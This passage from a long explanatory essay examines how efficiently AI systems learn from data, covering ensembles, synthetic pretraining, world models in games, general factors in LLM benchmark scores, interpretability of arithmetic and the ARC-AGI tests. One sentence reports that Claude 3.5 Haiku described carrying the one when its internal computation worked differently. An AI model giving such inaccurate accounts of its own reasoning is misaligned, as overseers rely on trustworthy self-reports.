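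The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. It predicted new text as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. The team also reports that about a fifth of the data could be enough to match the standard method, but that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

The ensemble had 7 billion parameters, 700 times the compute-optimal number for 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla law. If each model went through the text 16 times, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training took about 11,000 times as much computation as training a compute-optimal model on the same text once. Running the result need not take so much computation. In another experiment, the team had eight small models generate text and trained a single model of the same small size on a mixture of that text and the original. The single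 model kept 83 percent of the improvement gained by combining the eight.

The methods also reduced the data a trained model needed to get better at mathematics. The team continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens, so the team claims a 17.5-fold reduction in data. This probably overstates the reduction, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used standard settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. Still, the result is an improvement in marginal data efficiency, which Patel considers the main weakness of current models.

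The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest in data efficiency. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time, and the model that best predicts unseen text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. A later method raised the gain to about 12.9-fold and matched a strong earlier ensemble with less than a quarter as many passes over the text.

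An ensemble with 18 billion parameters has 180 for every token it trains on. The brain has a much higher ratio, with about 500,000 synapses for every word a person meets by adulthood. A tenfold saving also exceeds the seven- or eightfold saving that the Chinchilla law allows from size alone, which suggests that the law's constants depend on how researchers train the model. But a model trained in the ordinary way on a billion tokens is very weak by current standards, so an ensemble that matches it after 100 million tokens is still far less capable than a teenager who has heard as many words.

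The saving also doesn't seem to grow with scale. The Stanford team repeated its tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and as the data increased, the error of every method fell at nearly the same rate. If a fivefold saving applied to the largest training sets, it would reduce them from 40 trillion tokens to about 8 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood.

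### Getting more out of the training material

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model doesn't directly learn how two articles on the same subject relate. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes how Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use these relationships in a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They find pairs of similar documents in the training text and train a model to write one when given the other. To do this well, the model has to work out what the first document is about and express the idea differently. They then use this model to write new documents and add them to the training mix.

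The experiments used models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, much closer to commercial scale than BabyLM or the Slowrun. Models trained with the method answered questions better than models that saw the original documents repeatedly. Their gain was up to 60 percent of the gain from having 20 times as many different documents. Because each further document helps less than the last, 60 percent of the gain corresponds to less than 12 times as much data, and to about six times as much if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. The final training runs processed equal numbers of tokens, but the method needs extra computation to match the documents, train the writer and generate the text.

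Lee and colleagues (2026) went further by first training their models on non-language data from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule based on each cell's neighbours. The team generated many automata, each with its own random rule, and used a file-compression program to filter out the trivial and chaotic ones. A model can predict the next state of the grid only by inferring the rule from earlier states. Researchers call this training pre-pretraining because it comes before ordinary pretraining.

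After about 160 million tokens of this, the models learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and their perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, was up to 6 percent lower. The method helped with web text, mathematics and code. It also worked better than a first phase of training on ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the team reset the layers that relate parts of the input to each other. The models had apparently learned something about finding a rule in what they had just seen, which is useful in any domain.

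This is the closest any of the language experiments comes to a general improvement in learning, and it saved computation as well as data. But the effect is small, and we don't know how it compares with other uses of the same resources. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not explicitly compared such methods at equal computation when text is scarce and when it is plentiful. When text is scarce, heavy weight decay and ensembles are alternatives to pre-pretraining. Other researchers are trying different starting material. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), whose methods produced an entry in the current BabyLM round, uses piano music as one of its sources of structure.

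### Practising in a learned simulator

Game-playing programs have saved much more data, mostly with world models. Such a program plays for a while and records its observations, actions and rewards. It then trains a network, the world model, to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and action. Starting from a stored situation, the program chooses an action, uses the network to predict the result, and repeats this for a number of steps. Afterwards it adjusts its choices in favour of those that led to more predicted reward. If it simulates 15 steps from each of 100,000 stored situations, it gets 1.5 million steps of practice without playing the real game, and it can do this again whenever its choices change. When it returns to the real game, its new behaviour takes it into unfamiliar situations, and it uses the results to correct the world model.

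Imagined practice adds computation but no new facts about the game. If the program has never encountered a key opening a door, it can't learn this from its world model, unless the model happens to predict it correctly from something similar.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also uses its world model to plan while it plays. Before each move, it samples a limited number of actions and simulates what would follow, running most of its simulations on the promising ones. It also uses its latest world model to reanalyze old experience and find better actions. The standard test allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores zero and the human reference player scores one, the program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

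The results behind that average were uneven. The program beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11, sometimes by a very wide margin. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives these rounded scores for six of the games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
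| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

One game at ten times the human level would offset nine complete failures in the average, so the median is more informative. EfficientZero V2 does best in games that reward quick reactions and give points constantly. It does worst in games where a player has to explore a maze or carry out a long series of steps before scoring. People have an advantage in those games because they already have ideas about what is worth trying, and they are much slower when researchers disguise the objects. EfficientZero V2 has to find the first reward largely by chance, and until it does, its world model has nothing useful to predict.

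Dreamer 4 (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, avoids this difficulty by learning from recordings of people. Its task was to find diamonds in Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and making a series of tools first. The team trained a large world model on 2,500 hours of video from paid players, together with their mouse movements and key presses. The rewards came from notes on what happened in the recordings. The program then practised entirely inside the world model. It became the first to find diamonds without playing the real game during training, and clearly outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

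The team also tested how many of the recordings needed to include the players' actions. With all 2,500 hours of video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard data, the world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all the action data. This could matter for robots, since video of people doing things is plentiful but very little of it records their muscle movements. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work. The players in the videos also already knew how to play, so Dreamer 4 benefited from their exploration without doing any itself.

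World models haven't closed the data-efficiency gap in driving either. Waymo and Tesla both train their software in learned simulators that generate realistic sensor data, and both still rely on huge numbers of real miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that the lack of a world model can't explain why their training is inefficient, and gives more weight to the explanation that their networks must be small enough to fit in a car.

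Developers of language models have had less reason to use world models. Much of their reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the outcome, is in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. A commenter on the same essay noted that running a program usually takes less computation and is more accurate than having a large network predict the result. World models become attractive when real attempts are slow or expensive, as in running a company or a laboratory, but nobody has yet demonstrated one general enough for such work.

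### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes doesn't think these programs have become efficient in the sense that matters for comparing them with people. He would count all 40 million of AlphaZero's games even if only 100 had been real, because people aren't paying attention to the world while they replay a memory. He accepts that repeated passes over text and practice in a simulator are valuable to an engineer with plenty of computation and little data, but he considers them somewhat off topic in a comparison of people with current AI systems.

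One commenter asked whether people might unconsciously run simulations much faster than real time. Byrnes didn't find that plausible. Sleep is an obvious difficulty for his argument, since a sleeping person has little new experience to miss. But even if the brain replayed experience all night at 20 times normal speed, eight hours of sleep would add only 160 hours of practice to 16 waking hours, or about ten hours for each waking hour, compared with 400,000 games for each real one in the AlphaZero example.

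Byrnes has also argued that the first EfficientZero still relied on brute force, but in a less obvious form. The program plans one time step at a time, whereas a person who decides to go to the shop for cucumbers has made a plan that covers millions of muscle movements, and can revise it at any level of detail. Byrnes was sceptical that step-by-step planning would scale to common sense about the real world, though he admitted that this could sound like moving the goalposts. Another commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* agreed that planning at several time scales is crucial, but thought engineers could add it. In his view, language models already do it to some extent, because language can describe an action at any scale.

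Those who disagree with Byrnes answer that only real-world data are scarce. In a discussion of the first EfficientZero, one participant described its two hours of play as about 1,000 short attempts and asked which important or dangerous tasks could supply that many. If each attempt took 20,000 hours, the total would be 20 million hours, ten million times what EfficientZero had. The participant thought a large company might be able to afford the necessary computation by about 2030. On this view, a machine could learn long projects from a realistic number of examples, and the amount of practice in between wouldn't matter.

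Byrnes replied that many tasks don't produce the right kind of data. Researchers publish their finished articles but hardly ever record how they worked out what to write. A system trained on the articles may learn their insights without getting better at having new ones. This objection seems stronger than the one about attention, because more computation doesn't solve the problem. A world model can only simulate what can be learned from its data, and articles contain little about the thinking behind them.

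Which experience to count depends on the forecast. Someone who wants to know whether a robot could learn a job from a month of recordings should count only real experience. Byrnes's prediction that AGI will need no more than a gaming graphics card depends on the total of real and imagined experience, because imagined practice also uses processor time. If the known ways to save data all need huge amounts of imagined practice, they support forecasts in which computation replaces data as the main obstacle.

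### Data efficiency without generality

These narrow systems don't contradict the claim that broad capability brings data efficiency, since only a broad system that needs a lot of data would do that. But they do show that a system can be data-efficient without being broadly capable. EfficientZero V2 starts afresh with each game, so learning Asterix doesn't help it play Seaquest. The Slowrun ensembles predict text well for the amount they have read but can do little else. If a new system learns some task from ten times less data, that doesn't necessarily mean it is any closer to general intelligence.

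A learning algorithm can master many more tasks than any single program it trains. DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned over 150 tasks with the same settings, including finding diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. This is some evidence that a single short algorithm can work in many domains, at least in games and simulated control. But each trained program could do only the task it had practised. DreamerV3 starts each new task from scratch, whereas a person who has played 150 games would learn the next one faster.

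Most of these methods also use more computation to reduce the amount of data needed, as we would expect from the theory of universal prediction. GPT-BERT's training method and pre-pretraining on cellular automata are partial exceptions, but their data savings are modest. We can't calculate the combined savings from different methods by multiplying their individual savings, because their effects may overlap. For example, ensembles and synthetic documents both help a model avoid memorising its training text, so adding synthetic documents may help less when ensembles are already in use.

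These results don't refute the idea that intelligence has a compact core, because nobody claims that these systems contain it. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be some undiscovered form of reinforcement learning with a world model. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer belong to the same broad family, but he doesn't expect its known members to generalise as people do. He also rejects the view that the brain is like an enormous language model and owes its efficiency to its size, though he grants that this view is consistent. His reasons include that the brain keeps learning throughout life and that its cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

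These experiments weaken one argument for a compact core of general intelligence. Within a few years, and with fairly ordinary ideas, engineers have cut the data needed by a factor of about ten in small language models and a hundred in Minecraft. If known algorithms could barely improve their use of data, the speed of human learning would be a strong reason to expect a radically different one. The savings came from fixed tasks, so they don't show whether the same ideas can help a system learn unfamiliar tasks faster. To find out, researchers would have to train one program on many games in succession and check whether each new game takes less practice than the last.

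## Whether abilities in frontier models rise together

Frontier models allow a broader test than game-playing programs do, because one network learns many subjects. If a single mechanism produced all of a network's abilities, a model with a better version of that mechanism should do better at everything. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. AI researchers have applied the psychologists' statistical methods to language models and found that the models' abilities rise together even more closely than people's do, though they disagree about why.

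### How factor analysis works

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. Next, they calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores on one rise in exact proportion to the scores on the other and 0 if they are unrelated. They then find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variation measures how well a single number per model could reproduce the whole table.

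If every pair among *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

The first principal component of ten uncorrelated tests explains 10 percent of the variance. This rises to 55 percent if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and to 82 percent if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

Strict factor analysis first sets aside whatever is specific to each test, including luck, so it gives a somewhat lower figure for the same data. When all the tests correlate equally, at *r*, the figure is *r*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and that the largest factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence.

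### What the scores of language models show

Ilić and Gignac looked for a similar factor in language models. They took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. All 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 models that had only been pretrained. Later analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

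| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | tests created since 2023 | about half |
| People, for comparison | | typical sets of mental tests | 40–50% |

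The pattern also appears outside English. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75 percent of the variation in models' scores across eight tests of Danish.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all verbal or mathematical, which probably made their factor look stronger, since mental tests for people usually include spatial problems. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired. On the six shortest tests the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. Epoch's data were more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, which may be why its figure is the lowest. The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found a single factor with another that found three (reasoning,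 comprehension and language modelling), and attributes the disagreement to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

Still, the common factor is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks from its scores on simple tests, using a formula they had fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on the common factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model one number for its capability and each test one number for its difficulty, on a shared scale. A model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the test's difficulty. The shared scale makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

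A single scale of ability works less well when it includes people as well as models. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries four scales of ability instead of one. Abilities that rise together in language models need not rise together in every possible mind.

Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller component, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at office tasks and at operating a computer, but relatively bad at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks in which a model works by itself for many steps, and this apparently didn't make its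 models exceptional at mathematics.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Test scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

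### Why a common factor doesn't imply one mechanism

A rich hospital may have both better heart surgeons and a better eye clinic than a poor one. A factor analysis of a hundred hospitals would find a strong general factor, but it would reflect their budgets, and heart surgery would still have little in common with eye surgery. For language models, the obvious counterpart of the budget is training computation. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, built with one recipe at several sizes, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which accounted for over 90 percent of the differences in that component.

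Progress over time can also make scores on different tests rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between tests is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for tests of different subjects as for tests of the same subject. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than a 2025 model at everything. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Most of the common factor therefore remains, though it could still reflect how much money companies have, because a rich company and a poor one can release models in the same month.

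Krakauer also thinks the general factor has started to break up. On four of the tests, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The second figure comes from four models, and he says it can't be confirmed statistically. Some of the tests had also become too easy to show differences among the best models. When he added models one at a time to the whole set, the first component never explained less than 90 percent of the variation.

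His second argument is that the general factor hides specialised abilities that trade off against each other. After he removed that factor from the scores on five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But this average is almost no evidence of trade-offs, because removing a component that weights all five tests about equally forces each model's leftover scores to add up to roughly zero, and five such quantities must have an average correlation of about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests some narrower groupings under the general factor.

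Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In the early twentieth century, Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike proposed that the mind has a huge number of small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If every test uses a random half, any two tests share about half of their processes, and their scores should correlate at about 0.5 even without a general ability. This is close to the human figure. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list the standard objections to this theory in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. For example, repeating digits forwards and backwards should use mostly the same processes, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave the rest intact.

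Van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. A good short-term memory makes it easier to learn clever strategies, and clever strategies make better use of memory. The model adapts equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem. If *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ its rate of growth, *K*ᵢ the limit it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ the help it gets from ability *j*, then

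rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ × (1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ × (sum of *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over the other abilities) / *K*ᵢ

Each ability stops growing when *x*ᵢ equals *K*ᵢ plus the total help it gets from the others. Suppose two abilities each add half of their own level to the other. Someone with limits of 100 and 60 then reaches levels of about 173 and 147, so the strong ability has raised the weak one. If the two limits vary equally and independently across people, the final levels will correlate at 0.8. Anyone who saw only the final scores would find a strong general factor, although the model doesn't contain one.

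The evidence on whether people develop this way is mixed. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes far better than a model with a single growing general ability. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. But mutualism also suggests that the general factor should get stronger as children grow. Gignac's *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), which covered 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, found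 only a slight rise in childhood, which differences in the number of tests could explain.

Mutualism would produce something like bundling without a single mechanism. If a model's reading ability helped it learn medicine, and its knowledge of medicine helped it learn biology, each new subject would take less data than the last, even if the network handled every subject with separate parts. Without such help, a model could have the same general factor and still learn every subject from scratch. The factor can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it summarises the scores that models have reached and doesn't measure how many examples they needed. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or only achievement.

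### The data behind each skill

The argument that models learn skills separately rests mostly on how companies train them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate data, since an automatic check picks out a model's successful attempts for it to learn from. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so companies need expert demonstrations in every field they care about. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply this work by recruiting people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and securities filings, and consultants to draft market research. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. If skill at one of these jobs carried over fully to the others, companies would have little reason to pay for demonstrations of so many.

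They might have some reason, though. A law firm hires people with general intelligence and still teaches them its own way of drafting a contract. Even if a model's general ability let it write a nearly good enough securities filing, a company that sells to banks could find the last few percent of quality worth buying. The number of examples per skill is better evidence for Patel's view than the number of skills, because a new lawyer needs to see only a few of the firm's contracts to learn how it drafts them.

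Patel also argues that data must be the main cause of progress, because open models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones so quickly. He cites Epoch's estimate that they were only four months behind. A company that is behind can train on a leading model's answers to its questions, which is called distillation, but it can't see the leader's training tricks or design details. Patel reasons that if those were responsible for most progress, catching up would be harder.

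Fast copying is weaker evidence than what he says about expert data. Companies also learn each other's methods from published papers and from employees who change jobs. And if a leading model did have a strong general ability, its answers would reflect that ability, and a model trained on them could pick up some of it. Fast copying may show that most of what matters is in the data, but a model could be learning either one general skill or many separate ones from it.

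### Whether training on one subject helps with others

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open models trained to reason and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had gained little in other areas. The researchers then tested transfer directly by training one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. The model often lost general abilities when it imitated worked solutions, but its gains carried over well to other subjects when it learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. The lack of transfer in many models therefore came at least partly from the training method, though someone who looked only at finished models would have attributed it to the subject.

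Other experiments also found transfer. In *Logic-RL*, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The model got better at competition mathematics, which the training didn't include.

But transfer seems to depend on the model's pretraining data. Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues gathered 92,000 problems in six areas for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also from 2025. Mathematics, programming and science improved easily when the team trained a model on other areas, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with direct training. The team points out that pretraining data contains a great deal of the first three and little of the others. This fits with *Logic-RL*, where mathematics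 improved without direct training.

Reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model to use what it already knows more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues) supports this interpretation. The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more problems when given many attempts. If that is generally true, training on mathematics helps with science because the model had already learned the science in pretraining. Transfer would then be weakest in unfamiliar areas, where a model would most need it to learn from little data. The study used fairly small models and short training runs compared with those at the leading companies, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier.

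### What the networks compute

Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it solves a problem with one general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic because it can be done with a short procedure taught in school. They switched off parts of several language models to find the ones that mattered, then recorded when individual neurons became active. Each important neuron followed a simple rule of thumb. One might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another when the first number is even. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually gets the most support overall. The team found neither the school procedure nor a memorised table of sums. They also checked earlier versions of one model and found that it had relied on such rules of thumb from early in training.

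Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the answer and another to work out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one. The part that combined a final 6 with a final 9 also became active in different kinds of text, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. So part of the model's method for addition can be general even though the method isn't a single algorithm.

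Networks can find compact procedures. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a small transformer trained on addition with remainders, as on a clock face. The network first memorised the sums it saw. After much more training on the same sums, it developed a method based on trigonometry that also worked on sums it had not seen. Ordinary pretraining presumably does less to encourage such methods, since arithmetic is a tiny part of the text and rough rules already predict most of it.

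These findings support the ensemble picture only for the trained network, because one short training procedure produced all of its rules of thumb. A person who knows the times tables and a few shortcuts also has an untidy collection of arithmetic tricks.

Other studies suggest that facts and reasoning are partly separate in neural networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues sorted the components of a model's weights by how much they matter across many different inputs, then removed the ones that matter only for a few. The edited model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised, but it did about as well as before on logical reasoning and on questions that came with the relevant text. It got worse at recalling facts without such text and at arithmetic. The drop in arithmetic makes sense if arithmetic depends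 on many narrow rules, and it is a reason not to treat everything we call reasoning as a single ability.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the documents usually didn't contain the answer, and the same ones influenced the answers to many questions of one type, often because they demonstrated the method. A page that shows how to calculate a slope can therefore help a model with more questions than a page that gives the height of a mountain.

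### A small "cognitive core"

If reasoning can be separated from facts, a model that didn't store the facts could be much smaller. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, proposed this in 2025. He wants a "cognitive core" of at most a few billion parameters that can reason and looks up facts it hasn't stored. In an interview with Patel, he guessed that a billion parameters might eventually be enough. He thinks memorising the internet may hold models back, because they rely on recall when they should reason.

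Storing facts takes up space in a model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies to measure this, and found that a well-trained model holds about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model can reason well while knowing few facts. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 80 percent on a test of competition mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is generally thought to be much larger, scored 75 percent. On a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 got 3 percent right and GPT-4o got 39 percent. The general factor across models can be strong despite exceptions this large, because most developers don't try to build such uneven models.

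The model size needed for a given score has also fallen quickly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the trend more generally in *Densing Law of LLMs*, from 2024. They estimated how large a model from a fixed reference series would have to be to match each new open model, and divided that by the new model's real size. The best ratio doubled about every three months. At that rate, a model less than a tenth the size could reach the same score a year later. Both measures depend on tests that developers can prepare for, so the real improvement may be smaller.

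These small models don't learn from less data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion, over four times as many. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion, many of them from exercises and explanations written by GPT-4o. A model that learns from a larger one also benefits from the larger model's training data, so its own token count is lower than the amount of data it took to produce its abilities. Such a model is compact in that it takes little compute to run. If Karpathy is right, a capable reasoner might one day fit on a phone, but its makers might still have to train a giant model on most of the internet first.

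## Learning unfamiliar puzzles: tiny networks and frontier models

Some networks far smaller than the core Karpathy has in mind can solve abstract puzzles without any training on text. The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Frontier models take the same tests, so we can compare very compact learners with very broad ones.

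ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains why knowledge should be of little use on its tests. They assume only ideas that people have at birth or pick up very early, for example that objects persist and can move, and they avoid language and anything else specific to a culture. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, scores models on puzzles that it doesn't publish.

### What the three tests ask for

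An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to infer that rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and the second is identical except that yellow fills every area the green completely encloses. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

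Language models didn't become good at unfamiliar puzzles just by growing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that their scale increased more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34 percent. Scores rose quickly once systems did more work on each puzzle, either by adjusting their weights to its examples or by reasoning at length before answering. In March 2026, models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly. This counts against the simplest form of bundling, because models grew broader for years but gained little of this kind of data efficiency until developers added these methods.

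ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required solvers to combine several rules, apply them in sequence or work out what a symbol stood for. People took about ten times longer than on the earlier version. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and that language models without reasoning had solved none.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short games in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers wanted every game to be new, and they used program length to check this. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter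 than two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A model that needs 20 actions where the human figure is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. (There is a small bonus for beating people, but it can't raise a game's total above 100 percent.) Later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers hoped this would permit the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. In the terms used here, the score measures in-context data efficiency, since the model's weights don't change while it plays.

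The games count as solvable by people because at least two of the ten testers finished each one, but most individuals would score far below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### Networks that learn from a few grids

The smallest system to do well on ARC-AGI-1 is CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and adjusts them so that the network can reproduce the known grids from as short a description as possible. The network's output for the missing grid is its answer. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics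 card.

CompressARC is a practical method related to Solomonoff's that needs little compute. It is remarkably data-efficient for a network trained from scratch, since it only ever receives a handful of grids. But Liao and Gu designed the network to work the same way when a puzzle is rotated or recoloured, so it doesn't have to learn those symmetries. It is good at filling in missing parts of patterns and drawing lines between points, but it can't count or repeat an operation many times.

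The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. Its two connected networks, one updating faster than the other, repeatedly revise an answer. Sapient trained it on the examples from about 1,000 puzzles, including the evaluation puzzles but without their answers. The company also added up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, altered by rotating, flipping and recolouring (augmentation). Sapient reported a score of 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed it largely to the two-speed design, which was based on the brain.

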